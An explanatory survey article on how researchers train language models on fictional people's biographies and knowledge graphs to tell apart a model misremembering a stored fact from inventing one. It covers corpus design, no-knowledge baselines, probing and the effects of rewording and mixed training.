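# Training language models on fictional people and facts to separate misremembering from making things up

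## Why is it hard to tell misremembering from making things up?

Language models, the programs behind chatbots like ChatGPT, sometimes state falsehoods about people, such as a wrong birthplace or an employer the person never had. Researchers commonly call all such errors hallucinations, but the word covers two different failures. Misrecall is when the model has stored the correct fact but fails to produce it, and invention is when it has stored nothing on the point but produces a specific answer anyway. A user who sees only the answer usually cannot tell which has happened. Since 2023, several research groups have tried to distinguish the two by training models on facts about fictional people, or on other facts whose every appearance in the training text the researchers control.

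A model asked for the birthplace of an obscure engraver, who was born in Leeds, might answer "Manchester". This error could have at least five causes. The model's training data may have contained nothing about her. It may have included one line about her from a museum catalogue, which the model didn't learn. The model may have learned the fact well enough to complete the catalogue's sentence correctly, but not to answer a question worded differently. It may have answered correctly at an earlier stage, then lost the fact when its developers trained it further. Or the catalogue may have listed Manchester by mistake, and the model reproduces that error.

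It is hard to tell from a model's answers alone whether it misremembered a fact or made one up. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the open model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January; the true date is in autumn. Because the dates all differed, the model was probably guessing, but a weakly held fact could also lose out to different wrong answers on different tries. Giving the same answer every time wouldn't prove that the model remembered something either, since when asked for a city, a model with nothing to go on may repeatedly give the most common one.

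### How a model comes to hold a fact

A language model is a very large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes them as the strengths of the connections between the small processing units of a neural network. Anything the model has learned about the engraver consists of small effects on many parameters, so nobody can look her up as they could in a table with one row per person.

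Training sets the parameters. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model then has a single task: given the tokens so far, assign a probability to every possible next token. The training procedure compares these probabilities with the token that actually follows and computes a loss, a measure of how badly the prediction went:

loss = −ln(probability given to the actual next token)

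Suppose engravers come from 200 cities in equal numbers, and the model has learned this but nothing about this particular engraver. After "she was born in", it gives Leeds a probability of 1/200, so the loss is ln 200, or about 5.3. If later training raises the probability to 0.9, the loss falls to about 0.1. After each batch of text, training adjusts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. One exposure, meaning one appearance of the fact in any wording, may change the probability of Leeds only slightly.

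Developers train language models in stages. Pretraining on a huge, mixed body of text produces a base model. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set, such as questions paired with good answers. Kalai and colleagues describe pretraining as density estimation, meaning that the base model learns to approximate the distribution of its training text. The model puts a plausible city after "born in" because ordinary writing does, and it can learn to do this without learning where any particular person was born.

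The same probabilities give the simplest measure of a model's confidence, which is the probability it assigns to its own answer. This measure can't reliably separate faulty memories from guesses, because a model can be confidently wrong whether or not it has stored the correct fact. In *HACK*, Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) collected questions that a model answered correctly and consistently when asked directly, then put the same questions in other settings and got wrong answers, some of them with high confidence. A model that lacks the fact can also be confident, for instance because it has memorised something false.

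### Sorting wrong answers by exposure, storage and extraction

To tell the cases apart, we need to know whether the training text contained the fact, whether the model's parameters store it, and whether the model can produce it in answer to a question worded differently from that text. *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu and Li, 2023) illustrates the difference between the last two with Abraham Lincoln. A model that has stored his birthplace but can't extract it may complete "Abraham Lincoln was born in" with Hodgenville, Kentucky, exactly as in the biography it trained on, and still fail to answer "Which city was Abraham Lincoln born in?"

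*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) uses a behavioural test of whether a model has stored a fact. The researchers give the model a Wikipedia passage cut off just before the name being tested and sample eight continuations. They count the fact as stored if more than half of the gradable continuations are right. In a second version, the passage ends in a direct question, and passing either version is enough. They switch off step-by-step reasoning because a model that reasons might work out an answer it hasn't stored.

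| What happened to the fact | In the training text? | Stored when the question comes? | The wrong answer is |
|---|---|---|---|
| It never appeared | No | No | Invention |
| It appeared, but training did not store it | Yes | No | Invention |
| The model stored it, but the question does not bring it out | Yes | Yes | Misrecall |
| The model stored it, and later training did damage | Yes | Perhaps | Misrecall if the fact is still there, otherwise invention |
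| The text had it wrong | Only a false version | Only the false version | Neither: accurate recall of an error |

If a fact appeared in the training text but the model didn't store it, a wrong answer about it is made up. The model produces "Manchester" from general patterns about engravers and English cities, just as it would for a person who never appeared in the text. Yet anyone who checked the text would find the engraver there and conclude that the model misremembered. This mistake matters because a remedy has to address how the model produced the error.

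Published work does not agree on how to classify facts that appeared in training but that the model did not store, which makes figures from different groups hard to compare. Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, study only errors on questions whose correct answer appears verbatim in the training set. This criterion is based on exposure, so it groups facts the model never stored with facts it stored but could not recall. Calderon and colleagues classify by storage, so they group unstored facts with facts that never appeared in training. Suslov (2026), in *Predicting Training Exposure and Response Reliability in a Small Language Model*, recorded which fictional biographies a 600-million-parameter model saw in fine-tuning, but still treats exposure as only a proxy for knowledge, because the model may not retain a biography it saw and may have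 seen the names and values from an excluded biography in other people's biographies.

Storage also comes in degrees. If training on the catalogue line doubles the probability of Leeds from 1/200 to 1/100, the loss drops from 5.3 to 4.6. The model has stored a trace of the fact, but it will still name another city 99 times in 100. Whether to call that a weak memory or none is a matter of convention. Calderon and colleagues put the threshold at one half and report that moving it does not change their findings, but that may not hold for facts that appeared only once or twice in training.

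Errors caused by later training can count as either misremembering or making things up, depending on whether that training erased the fact or only made it inaccessible. Other errors come from the training text itself, and Kalai and colleagues assume that any large body of text contains some. A model that repeats one of these is doing what it was trained to do, so a better memory would not help.

### What each kind of error calls for

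Calderon and colleagues suggest different repairs for the two failures. If a model has not stored a fact, the repair is to pretrain a larger model or use text that covers more. If it has stored the fact but cannot recall it, which they find is common in models such as GPT-5, the more promising repairs are post-training and letting the model reason before it answers. A developer who mistakes a recall failure for a missing fact may waste effort adding facts the model has already stored. A fact can also be in the training text without being stored. If the engraver's catalogue line was already in the corpus, adding it as though it were missing would not fix the problem, and the line would need to appear more often or the model would need more capacity.

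If a person never appeared in its training data, the model can either consult an outside source or decline to answer. Kalai and colleagues explain why models decline less often than they should. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with probability *p* of being right then earns *p* points on average, so even a guess at a birthplace with a one-in-200 chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost a point, the guess would earn *p* − (1 − *p*) on average, which is positive only when *p* exceeds one half. But declining to answer is the wrong remedy for misremembering, because it withholds an answer the model could have given. Hron and colleagues warn that fine-tuning a model to refuse when uncertain may make it too cautious.

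There is some direct evidence that the cause of an error determines what will fix it. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) asked two mid-sized models, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B, trivia questions in up to thirty rewordings each. They separated recoverable errors, which at least one rewording or change of settings corrected, from persistent errors, which none corrected. Seven existing methods that rely on uncertainty estimates corrected about 30 per cent of the recoverable errors they flagged and about 4 per cent of the persistent ones. Methods that bring in outside knowledge corrected roughly 20 per cent of the persistent errors.

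When Kim and colleagues added an instruction that invited the answer "I don't know", the share of wrong answers that were both persistent and confident fell from 36 to 4 per cent. Most of these were instead classed as expressed uncertainty. The drop overstates how reliably the models abstain, because a question counts as expressed uncertainty if the model never answers it correctly and voices doubt even once across all the conditions.

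Rewording a question only partly separates misremembering from making things up. A correct answer to a reworded question is decent evidence that the model has stored the fact, although with thirty tries a lucky guess will sometimes look like a memory. Failure on every rewording is much less informative, because the fact may be absent or may be stored where none of the thirty reached it. Kim and colleagues call both cases confabulation. They write that whether a model possesses a piece of knowledge "cannot be verified from the outside".

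### Why models trained on web text cannot settle the matter

Telling the first two rows of the table apart requires knowing what the training text contained, and for most leading models nobody outside the company knows that. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored thirteen developers on what they disclose. The average was about 40 points out of 100, down from 58 the year before. Training data was among the subjects they disclosed least about, and no company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the tests it reported.

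California and the European Union require developers to publish summaries of their training datasets, as Orr (2026) notes in *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, but no summary will reveal whether a particular engraver appears in the data. Models that anyone can download are often no better, because the download contains the parameters but not the training text. In a selected sample of releases, *What Carries Forward?* (2026) counts 27 with limited access to development material and 14 with substantial access to training code and data resources. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) applies the stricter formal open-source definition to sixteen notable releases and finds that none includes the data recipe the definition asks for.

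Even if the training text is open, there is a great deal of it to search. The *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model trained on about 12 trillion tokens. Part of that corpus was used a second time after stricter filtering, so the model was trained on some facts more than once. Training also started from an earlier model's parameters, so even a perfect index of the 12 trillion tokens would miss whatever the earlier model was trained on.

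*OLMoTrace* (2025) matches the output of the open OLMo models against their full training data within seconds. But it finds only verbatim matches, so a search for "born in Leeds" misses a catalogue that has "a native of Leeds". *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022) uses a looser method. For the question of where Dante was born, it counts the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. This catches paraphrases, but it also counts pages about Dante's exile from Florence that leave out his birth. Such counts can show a trend over thousands of questions, but they cannot establish that the training data contained a fact about a particular person even once.

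Searching training data by meaning is possible, but it takes a lot of computation and is incomplete. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, looked for reworded copies of test problems in the training data of Olmo 3. Processing all of its post-training data and 1 per cent of its pretraining data took about two days on eight high-end chips. They found equivalents for every problem in one programming test and for 76 per cent of those in another, and no single standard filter removed more than 6.5 per cent of the matching pairs. These percentages do not carry over to facts such as birthplaces, because the study covered only programming problems and counted a training item as equivalent even if it posed a more general task. Repeated facts are also hard to find, however. Hron and colleagues note that the same information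 can recur many times in ordinary text even after developers have removed the duplicates.

Correct answers are no easier to interpret than wrong ones. Allen-Zhu and Li point out that if a web-trained model gives Lincoln's birthplace, it may have extracted the fact from a biography, or it may have memorised the answer to the same question on a quiz page, a problem known as data contamination. Deleting the question from the corpus and retraining would not solve this, because the corpus may still contain a question about where Lincoln grew up, or a version in French or broken English. So researchers cannot tell whether a web-trained model was ever trained on a fact it gets wrong, or whether it extracted a fact it gets right. For this reason, Hron and colleagues and Allen-Zhu and Li trained models from scratch on text whose every fact they controlled.

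## How is a training corpus of fictional people built?

Many of these experiments use or adapt bioS, a corpus that Allen-Zhu and Li built in 2023 to describe 100,000 fictional people. A program draws each name from lists of 400 first names, 400 middle names and 1,000 surnames, which allow 160 million combinations, and draws again if the full name is already taken. It then picks a birth date, a birth city, a university, a major and an employer, each from a fixed list in which every value is equally likely. The sixth attribute, the city where the person works, is always where the employer has its headquarters.

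The program turns each profile into text by filling in sentence templates. It has between 46 and 52 templates for each attribute and chooses one at random. The table shows the profile of one fictional person, Anya Briar Forger, and the sentence that states each attribute.

| Attribute | Possible values | Her value | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | October 2, 1996 | Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996. |
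| Birth city | 200 | Princeton, NJ | She spent her early years in Princeton, NJ. |
| University | 300 | Massachusetts Institute of Technology | She received mentorship and guidance from faculty members at Massachusetts Institute of Technology. |
| Major | 100 | Communications | She completed her education with a focus on Communications. |
| Employer | 263 | Meta Platforms | She had a professional role at Meta Platforms. |
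| Work city | Depends on employer | Menlo Park, CA | She was employed in Menlo Park, CA. |

The last column, read from top to bottom, is her complete biography. Nobody checked the profiles for plausibility. Birth years range from 1900 to 2099, and a person named Alondra Bennett Rooney, born in 1909, studied data science. Implausible profiles do no harm because the models start from random parameters and have no knowledge of the world that could contradict them.

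In the basic version, each person has one biography, and the sentences always come in the same order. Allen-Zhu and Li also made versions with up to five biographies per person, some in different templates and some with the sentences shuffled, to test whether varied wording makes facts easier to extract. In a 2024 sequel, they increased the population to as many as 20 million and had the program generate a new biography each time a person came up in training. With 50 templates for each of six sentences and 720 possible sentence orders, there are 50⁶ × 720, or about 11 trillion, possible texts per person. A fact could therefore appear 1,000 times in training, almost certainly in a different biography each time.

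Template sentences are still stiffer than real biographies, so Allen-Zhu and Li also built a more natural corpus, called bioR. They gave the profiles to Llama, a language model from Meta, and prompted it to write a 50-word biography of each person, sampling again until all six attributes appeared. Llama also added details that weren't in the profiles. It wrote that Nicole Kevin Pratt had a husband and three children, and that Hunter Bennett Kenny, born in 2033, interned for Senator Chuck Schumer. It also wrote that Kenny settled in Brooklyn, although he works in Wisconsin, and a model trained on the corpus might confuse the two places. The researchers still know the six attributes they ask about, but they no longer have a full list of the claims about each person in the corpus.

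### Why the attributes are independent

Each person's attributes are drawn independently, so that no fact can be inferred from another. If people born in Princeton usually went to Princeton University, a model could often name the right university for such a person without having stored anything about her education. With independent attributes, a right answer comes from either memory or luck, and the chance of a lucky guess is easy to calculate, such as 1 in 300 for a university.

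Work city is the exception, because a model that has stored Anya's employer, and has learned that Meta's employees work in Menlo Park, can give her work city without having stored it separately. Guessing is also more accurate for work city, since 13.7 per cent of the companies have their headquarters in New York and a model that always answers "New York" is right about that often. *How do language models learn facts?* (Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) removes the link between employer and city in its adaptation of bioS by drawing each person's current location from the 800 largest cities in the world, whatever the employer.

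Other groups have let some facts about a person depend on others to make their people more believable. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) sets each death year between 30 and 100 years after birth and no later than 2020. Someone born in 1980 must have died between 2010 and 2020, so a model that has stored only the birth year has a one-in-eleven chance of guessing the death year. A score on death years therefore partly measures memory for birth years.

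Overlapping lists cause a different problem. In bioS, New York can be a birthplace or a workplace. A model that gives New York as the birthplace of someone who works there may have mixed up two stored facts or named a common city. *Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) describes a biography corpus whose lists do not overlap across attributes. The corpus also has 100 templates per attribute, spread evenly over five length ranges.

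### Separating memory for facts from memory for sentences

The obvious way to test a model trained on the biographies is to show it the start of a sentence and see whether it completes the sentence correctly. The bioS templates are not ideal for this. One produces "She calls Palmdale, CA her birthplace", where the word that identifies the attribute comes after the city. If the sentences are in shuffled order, even a model that remembers this woman perfectly can't be sure after "She calls" that her birthplace comes next.

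Zucchet and colleagues therefore used a language model to help write 25 new templates per attribute, and checked by hand that the name and the words identifying the attribute always come before the value. A typical sentence about one of their fictional people begins "James Frida Zhu is a native of", so a model that has stored his birthplace has enough information to predict "Shanghai" with certainty. The researchers can track what the model has stored throughout training by measuring how well it predicts such values, without stopping to teach it to answer questions.

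A correct completion could still come from memorising the sentence word for word. To rule this out, Zucchet and colleagues used 20 of the 25 templates to write each person's training biographies and kept the other five, which differ from person to person, for evaluation. The model may have read "is a native of" in thousands of other biographies, but never after this man's name. If it completes the sentence correctly, it has linked Shanghai to him and not just to a string of words. If the researchers had kept back the same five templates for everyone, the model would never have seen their wording in training, and a failure might have reflected the unfamiliar wording rather than the model's memory.

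Allen-Zhu and Li tested extraction more directly, with six questions per person, such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" They pretrained a model on everyone's biographies, fine-tuned it on the questions and answers for half of the people, and then asked it about the other half. Fine-tuning teaches the model the format of the questions and answers. The model has never been trained on questions about the other half, so its answers about them have to come from their biographies. An answer counts only if it matches the correct one exactly.

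The model has read the biographies of the people in that second half, so they are not held-out people. To see what a model does when it has nothing to remember, Zucchet and colleagues created another 16,000 people who never appear in training. Their names and attributes come from the same lists as everyone else's. With 64,000 people in the training corpus and 900 possible first names, a held-out person shares a first name with about 70 people the model has read about. The full name is a new combination of familiar parts, much like the name of an obscure real person. The model has to treat the full name as a unit to recognise that the person is new.

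### The no-knowledge baseline

To interpret a model's loss on these values, researchers need to know what loss to expect from a model that remembers nobody. Zucchet and colleagues calculate this no-knowledge baseline for an ideal model that has learned how common each value is but nothing about any individual. For a single attribute, its average loss equals the entropy of the values:

H = −Σ p(v) log₂ p(v)

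Here p(v) is the share of people who have value v, and the sum runs over all values. If there are K equally common values, the formula reduces to log₂ K. A birth date in bioS has 200 possible years, 12 months and 28 days:

H = log₂(200 × 12 × 28) = log₂ 67,200 ≈ 16 bits

A bit is the information in one yes-or-no answer, so it takes about 16 well-chosen questions of this kind to identify a birth date. The same quantity is 11.1 with the natural logarithm, as used in the previous section's loss formula.

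The other independent attributes in bioS carry less information: about 7.6 bits for the birth city, 8.2 for the university, 6.6 for the major and 8.0 for the employer. The baseline for a whole corpus is the mean over its attributes, which is about 9.3 bits for the five independent attributes in bioS and about 9.8 for the six attributes in Zucchet and colleagues' corpus. When Zucchet and colleagues compare a model with the baseline, they add up its loss over all the tokens of a value. Averaging over tokens would make long university names look easier to remember than short ones.

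If the loss on people from the training corpus falls below the baseline, the model must have stored something about individuals. But the average loss does not show how that knowledge is spread. A loss of 8 bits on birth dates could mean that the model has stored half of the dates perfectly and none of the rest, or that it has narrowed every date down to about 256 candidates and would almost never give the right one. Zucchet and colleagues therefore also report accuracy, counting a value as correct only if the model predicts every token of it.

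For held-out people, no model can beat the baseline on average, because their attributes are unrelated to their names. A model that reproduced the overall frequencies would match it. A loss above the baseline means that the model puts too much probability on particular wrong values, so researchers can use the excess to measure confident invention.

### Three ways to control what a model has seen

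Allen-Zhu and Li trained their models from scratch, as did Zucchet and colleagues. This gives the most control because every fact in a model's parameters must come from the corpus, so the model has stored nothing about a person who isn't in it. But the models are small (124 million parameters for most of the bioS experiments and 44 million for most of Zucchet and colleagues') and were trained on little besides biographies. Later sections consider whether a large model trained on ordinary text behaves the same way.

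Other researchers start with an existing model and continue its training on fictional biographies. Dang and colleagues mainly used Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, and created 3,000 people. They kept 1,000 of them out of the continued training so that they would still be new to the model in later fine-tuning. They reworded the biographies of another 1,000 people 50 times each. They split the last 1,000 into ten groups and reworded each biography 5 times in one group, 10 times in the next, and so on up to 50, to imitate how some real people are written about more than others.

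*How Do LLMs Acquire New Knowledge?* (2025) uses a similar design but separates people who are completely new to the model from new facts about entities it already has some knowledge of. A few of its entities appear very often, and most appear rarely. In all such experiments, the researchers know how many times they showed the model a fact, but they have to assume that the fact was not in its earlier training data.

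The form of the added text also matters. Suslov fine-tuned a model on 155,844 questions and answers about his fictional people, and by the end it answered all 384 sampled training questions correctly. This shows that the training worked, but not that the model can extract facts from biographies, because it learned the facts as answers to questions.

Hron and colleagues controlled how often models saw each fact without inventing any people. They trained models from scratch on a knowledge graph, a database of real facts stored as triples. Each triple has a subject, a predicate and an object, such as an album, "has track" and the name of a song. The training data contains only these triples, with markers to show which part is which. The full training set has more than 550 million triples, and each appears exactly once per pass, so the number of passes equals the number of times the model sees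 each triple. The researchers can look up any answer in the database to see whether the model was trained on it.

They also kept 19,311 triples out of training and divided the data by subject so that all the facts about one person or album stayed together. Otherwise, a date of birth in the training data might have revealed the same person's age in the test.

Real facts contain regularities that bioS was designed to avoid. For example, a model might infer a person's nationality from the sound of their name, so a correct answer about an unseen subject is not always luck. The graph also states each fact in only one way, so the experiment can't distinguish between failing to store a fact and failing to extract it under a new wording. *A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) keeps the pattern of links from a graph based on Wikidata, the database behind Wikipedia, but replaces the names with fictional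 ones. The resulting graph has about 25,000 entities and 54,500 links.

### Checking that a made-up name is new

A model trained from scratch cannot have seen text about Anya Briar Forger before. An existing model might have seen text about her or about a real person with the same name. If its original training text is public, researchers can search it for the name. Srinivas, Khatwani and Pacheco (2026), in *Toward a Gricean Retreat*, did this for the Pythia models, which were trained only on the Pile, a large public collection of text. To compare the models' behaviour on real and unknown names, they had another language model invent replacements for the real ones. They then took 1,000 names for each type of fact, half real and half made up, and counted exact matches in the Pile.

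Depending on the type of fact, real names had a median of 112 to 1,989 matches in the main part of the collection, while made-up names had a median of 0 to 2. The made-up names are therefore rare but not always new, and those of people turned up more often than those of companies or products. Srinivas and colleagues had too many names to check them all, so they cannot guarantee that each one is new. A match is not necessarily a serious problem, since it may be a passing mention of a namesake that doesn't include a birthplace.

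Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, generated people's names with GPT-4o and, before training, dropped any that appeared in OpenWebText, an open reconstruction of the web pages used to train GPT-2. They used random letters for birthplaces, universities and companies, as in "University of Ukopnwm", and filtered those the same way. This filter is a reasonable check for GPT-2 XL, one of the four models they studied. The training data of the other three is not available, so for them the filter shows only that a name is uncommon on the web.

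*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (2026) generates names of places, drugs and diseases from the letter patterns of real ones and checks them against databases and web searches. A similar limit applies here, since by the paper's own account these steps cannot guarantee that a name was absent from undisclosed training data.

A model may treat a made-up name as real even if nobody has used that name before. *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026) reports a test with 156 real, fictional and made-up entities. Web searches had found no match for the made-up ones, and the researchers also measured whether Llama-3.3-70B treated each entity as real. They rejected five entities that the model misjudged, four of them made up.

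A model processes a name as a series of familiar pieces, so an invented name can still carry associations from real ones. Dang and colleagues paired English first names with Chinese surnames to avoid real people, and got names such as Darreus Hsiao. The combination is rare, but the model has probably been trained on text about many people called Hsiao, and the surname alone may make a Chinese university seem likely. Because the universities in this corpus are random, that guess would be no more accurate than any other, but it would still be an invention shaped by what the model has learned about similar names. Names made of random letters weaken these associations, but they also make the text less like what the model is normally trained on.

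### Which measurement tests what

Separating misrecall from invention takes more than one measurement. When a model misrecalls a fact, it passes a storage test but fails an extraction test. If it fails both, the training record can show only whether the model had a chance to learn the fact.

| What is in question | Measurement | Point of comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | Number of times the training text states the fact | None needed when training from scratch; with an existing model, earlier exposures may be missing from the count |
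| Storage | Loss or accuracy when the model completes a biography sentence, preferably in a template it has not seen with that person's name | No-knowledge baseline for loss; chance for accuracy |
| Extraction | Exact answers to questions about people whose biographies, but not questions, were in training | Score from always giving the most common value |
| Invention | Specific answers about held-out people, and the loss on their attributes | No-knowledge baseline; a higher loss means misplaced confidence |

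## Can a model store a fact and still fail to answer questions about it?

In the simplest version of their 2023 experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li pretrained a 124-million-parameter model on only one biography per person. By the end of pretraining, given the text of a biography up to an attribute, the model correctly predicted the attribute's first token more than 99 per cent of the time. Yet after fine-tuning on questions about half of the people, it correctly answered only 9.7 per cent of the questions about the other half.

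Neither more training nor a larger model helped. A model with 682 million parameters, trained on each biography 1,350 times, failed in the same way. The storage limits covered in the next section do not explain the result, because these models were very large for the number of people whose facts they had to store. Fine-tuning had not simply erased the biographies either. When Allen-Zhu and Li used LoRA, which freezes the original parameters and trains a small set of additional ones, the score was only slightly higher than when they adjusted every parameter.

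Knowledge augmentation, which means writing the same facts several times in different words or sentence orders, raised the score greatly. With five biographies per person, each in new wording and with its sentences shuffled, the model answered 96.6 per cent of the questions. Training took no longer, because the model still saw each person about 540 times, now spread over the five texts.

The 9.7 per cent is an average over six attributes, and most of it comes from two of them. The model gave the right birth date for 33 per cent of people and the right work city for 13.8 per cent, though always answering "New York" would have done almost as well on work cities. It gave the right employer for 1.1 per cent, compared with 0.4 per cent for guessing. The model did better on birth dates because in this version of the corpus the birth date always comes first, straight after the person's name.

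### What the employer is attached to

When the model reaches the employer in Anya Briar Forger's biography, it has already processed her name, birth date, birth city, university and major. Training lowers the loss on "Meta Platforms" no matter which of these details the model uses to predict it. There are more than 13 million possible combinations of birth date and birth city, so few of the 100,000 people share one. The model could therefore learn that whoever was born on October 2, 1996 in Princeton works for Meta, without linking the company to Anya's name. It would complete her biography correctly, but a question that gives only her name would leave out the birth date and city it uses to predict her employer.

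Only the name comes before the birth date, so the model has to link the two. But the model still failed two-thirds of the birth-date questions, so sentence order can't be the whole explanation.

To find out what the model had linked the employer to, Allen-Zhu and Li used probes, small classifiers that read a fact from a model's internal activations. They fed biographies into the pretrained model, with its main layers frozen, and recorded the last layer's activations at six points, each just before an attribute. For each attribute, they trained a linear classifier on these activations, along with a very small adjustment to how the model represents its input words. If the classifier can identify the employer at the first point, before the biography has stated any attribute, the model must have linked the employer to the name.

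With one biography per person, the probe got the first token of the employer right only 1 to 2 per cent of the time before it reached the word just before the employer. At that word, its accuracy jumped to nearly 100 per cent. With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, it was right 99.9 per cent of the time from the first point onwards.

| Biographies per person | Probe reads the employer before the first attribute | Employer questions answered correctly | All questions answered correctly |
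|---|---|---|---|
| One, in fixed order | 1–2% | 1.1% | 9.7% |
| Five wordings, in fixed order | 5.5% | 10.2% | 41% |
| One wording, in five random orders | 97.0% | 90.5% | 70% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 99.9% | 95.1% | 96.6% |

Shuffling makes the probe's task slightly easier, because the employer is the first attribute in about a sixth of shuffled biographies. That would account for a score of about 17 per cent, far below the figures in the last two rows. So sentence order mattered much more than wording for employers. When the employer can appear anywhere among the attributes, the name is the only cue that always precedes it.

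Another version of the corpus supports this explanation. It kept one biography per person in the original order but replaced every "she" or "he" with the full name. Accuracy on employer questions rose from 1.1 to 50.5 per cent, though this version added no new facts or sentence orders.

### Can the model use what a probe reads?

The probes probably did not learn the facts from their own training. Allen-Zhu and Li trained them on half of the people, and a person's employer is unrelated to everyone else's. If a probe correctly predicts the employer of someone outside that half, the information must come from the model's activations.

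It is harder to know whether the model can use the same information. Allen-Zhu and Li addressed this with a second probe, which received only a person's name. Across versions of the corpus, this probe's accuracy closely tracked the share of questions that the fine-tuned model answered correctly. This is good evidence that answering the questions requires the information to be linked to the name. But some agreement is to be expected, because both measurements involve making small changes to a pretrained model using half of the people and then testing it on the other half.

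A failed probe is weak evidence that a model hasn't stored a fact. In the one-biography model, the probe could recover hardly any employers from people's names, but the model had stored nearly all of them, since it reproduced them when given the rest of the biography.

A successful probe doesn't guarantee that the model can use the fact for every purpose either. In a companion paper, Allen-Zhu and Li found that models could state people's majors almost perfectly but could barely compare two majors.

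### Why it helps to mix questions with biographies

In the experiments so far, the model trained on biographies first and questions afterwards. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried mixed training, in which the model sees everyone's biographies and the questions about half of the people during the same pretraining run. With only one biography per person, the model answered 86.6 per cent of the questions about the other half. With the more natural biographies that Llama wrote, it answered 77.7 per cent.

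The model learned in an unusual order, starting with answers to questions about the people whose questions were in training, and then those people's biographies. It learned the other people's biographies later, and its answers about them improved after that. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to a student who prepares for a test by studying past exam papers. Questions and answers made up 80 per cent of the training tokens, far more than in ordinary pretraining, so the 86.6 per cent does not predict how models trained on web text would score.

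Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, offer an explanation of why mixing works. They fine-tuned three existing models, with 2.8 to 4 billion parameters, on biographies of 10,000 fictional people. The models stored the biographies under both procedures, but mixed training beat two-stage training by more than 38 percentage points on questions about people for whom the training data had included only biographies.

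The researchers explain this using the gradient, the direction in which training pushes a model to lower its loss. They computed one gradient for a biography sentence and another for the question about the same fact. In mixed training, the two gradients pointed in nearly the same direction for facts that the model went on to recall, so an update that helps with the sentence also helps with the question, and the model comes to represent both in a similar way. In two-stage training, the biographies shape the model's activations before training on questions begins. The gradients were less aligned, and the sentence and question ended up with different activations. For people's occupations, 76 per cent of cases in the mixed model passed the similarity threshold that separated successful from failed recall, compared with 20 per cent in the two-stage model.

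Zhang and colleagues also tested more directly whether the missing answers were stored. They trained a linear classifier to read answers from the activations that questions produce, then applied it unchanged to the activations that biographies produce. In the two-stage model, it recovered many facts from the biographies that it could not recover from the questions. Because the classifier was the same, the difference must lie in the activations, which means the model had stored these facts but the questions did not elicit them. The test assumes that a linear classifier reads out answers much as the model does, and it covers only facts added by fine-tuning.

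### How well-documented people help obscure ones

Allen-Zhu and Li found that a model can answer questions about people who have only one biography each if its training data also includes varied biographies of other people. They added 100,000 "celebrities" to the corpus, each with five reworded and shuffled biographies. The original 100,000 people kept one biography each, with its sentences in random order. They then fine-tuned the model on questions about the celebrities only. Its accuracy on questions about the original people was 86.8 per cent, up from 4.4 per cent without the celebrities. With the biographies that Llama had written, accuracy rose from 10.0 to 76.3 per cent.

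The text about the original people was identical in both cases, so adding the celebrities must have changed how the model stored it. Probes showed that the model now linked the original people's attributes more directly to their names. It had apparently learned to store facts under names in general, even for people with only one biography.

However, the other text has to be similar to the original people's biographies. When the researchers replaced the celebrities with Wikipedia articles and books, the model still struggled to answer questions about the original people. The benefit was also smaller when the celebrities' biographies were shuffled but the original people's were not.

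Because of the celebrity effect, the 9.7 per cent is a poor guide to how often models trained on web text fail. The web describes many real people in varied ways, so a model trained on it should learn to store facts in a form it can use to answer ordinary questions. But it may still fail to do this for a catalogue entry in an unusual format.

### Later tests of rewording

Several later studies confirm that repeating a fact in the same words is a poor way to make it usable. In *Facts in Stats* (Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis, 2025), very small models learned 100 abstract facts, each a pair of tokens placed in up to ten kinds of surrounding text. Every model eventually produced the facts perfectly in the kinds of text it had trained on. But when a fact had appeared in only one or two kinds, the model often failed to produce it in a new kind, and in some set-ups further training did not help.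 Models also took longer to learn facts that appeared in many kinds of text, so a moderate amount of variety worked best when training was limited.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) found something similar when adding single facts to Qwen3-4B, an open model with about 4 billion parameters. Training on one repeated statement could teach the model to recite the fact. Extending the training from 24 to 192 steps, however, did not improve its answers to questions that required applying the fact or combining it with others. Training on 24 different ways of recalling and restating the fact, also for 192 steps, reduced the gap in accuracy to 5.4 percentage points.

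Paraphrasing may not be enough for longer and more complicated texts. In *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?*, Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) continued training the open OLMo-2 models on 36 scientific papers, court opinions and medical case reports that the models had not seen. Paraphrases helped, but less so when each training step processed a larger batch of text. The researchers suggest that this is why earlier studies disagreed about the value of paraphrasing. Rewriting the documents as blog posts, textbook passages and questions with answers worked better, and the advantage grew with model size.

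One of their comparisons separates memory for wording from usable knowledge. They resumed training the 7-billion-parameter model under conditions close to its original pretraining, giving each version of the model the same amount of text about the documents. Before this training, the model correctly answered 34.3 per cent of multiple-choice questions about facts in the documents. Training on repeated originals raised this to 37.2 per cent, and training only on rewritten versions raised it to 42.3 per cent. Yet the model trained only on rewritten versions gave a lower probability to the correct endings of sentences based closely on the originals than the model trained on the originals did.

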